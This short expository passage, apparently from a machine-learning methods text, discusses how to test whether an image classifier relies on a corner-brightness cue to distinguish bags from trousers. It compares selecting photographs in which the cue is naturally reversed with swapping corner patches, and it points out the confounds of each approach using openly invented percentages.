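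Researchers can sometimes reverse a natural cue by choosing images instead of editing them. With the invented percentages for bags and trousers, 1,000 photographs of each would include about 600 bags with dark corners and 100 pairs of trousers with bright ones. A network that relied on the corner should do worse on these 700 photographs than on the rest. But bags with dark corners may also be smaller or have unusual shapes, which could itself make them harder to recognise. Exchanging only the corner patches between photographs would rule out these explanations, though it could leave unnatural edges around the patches.
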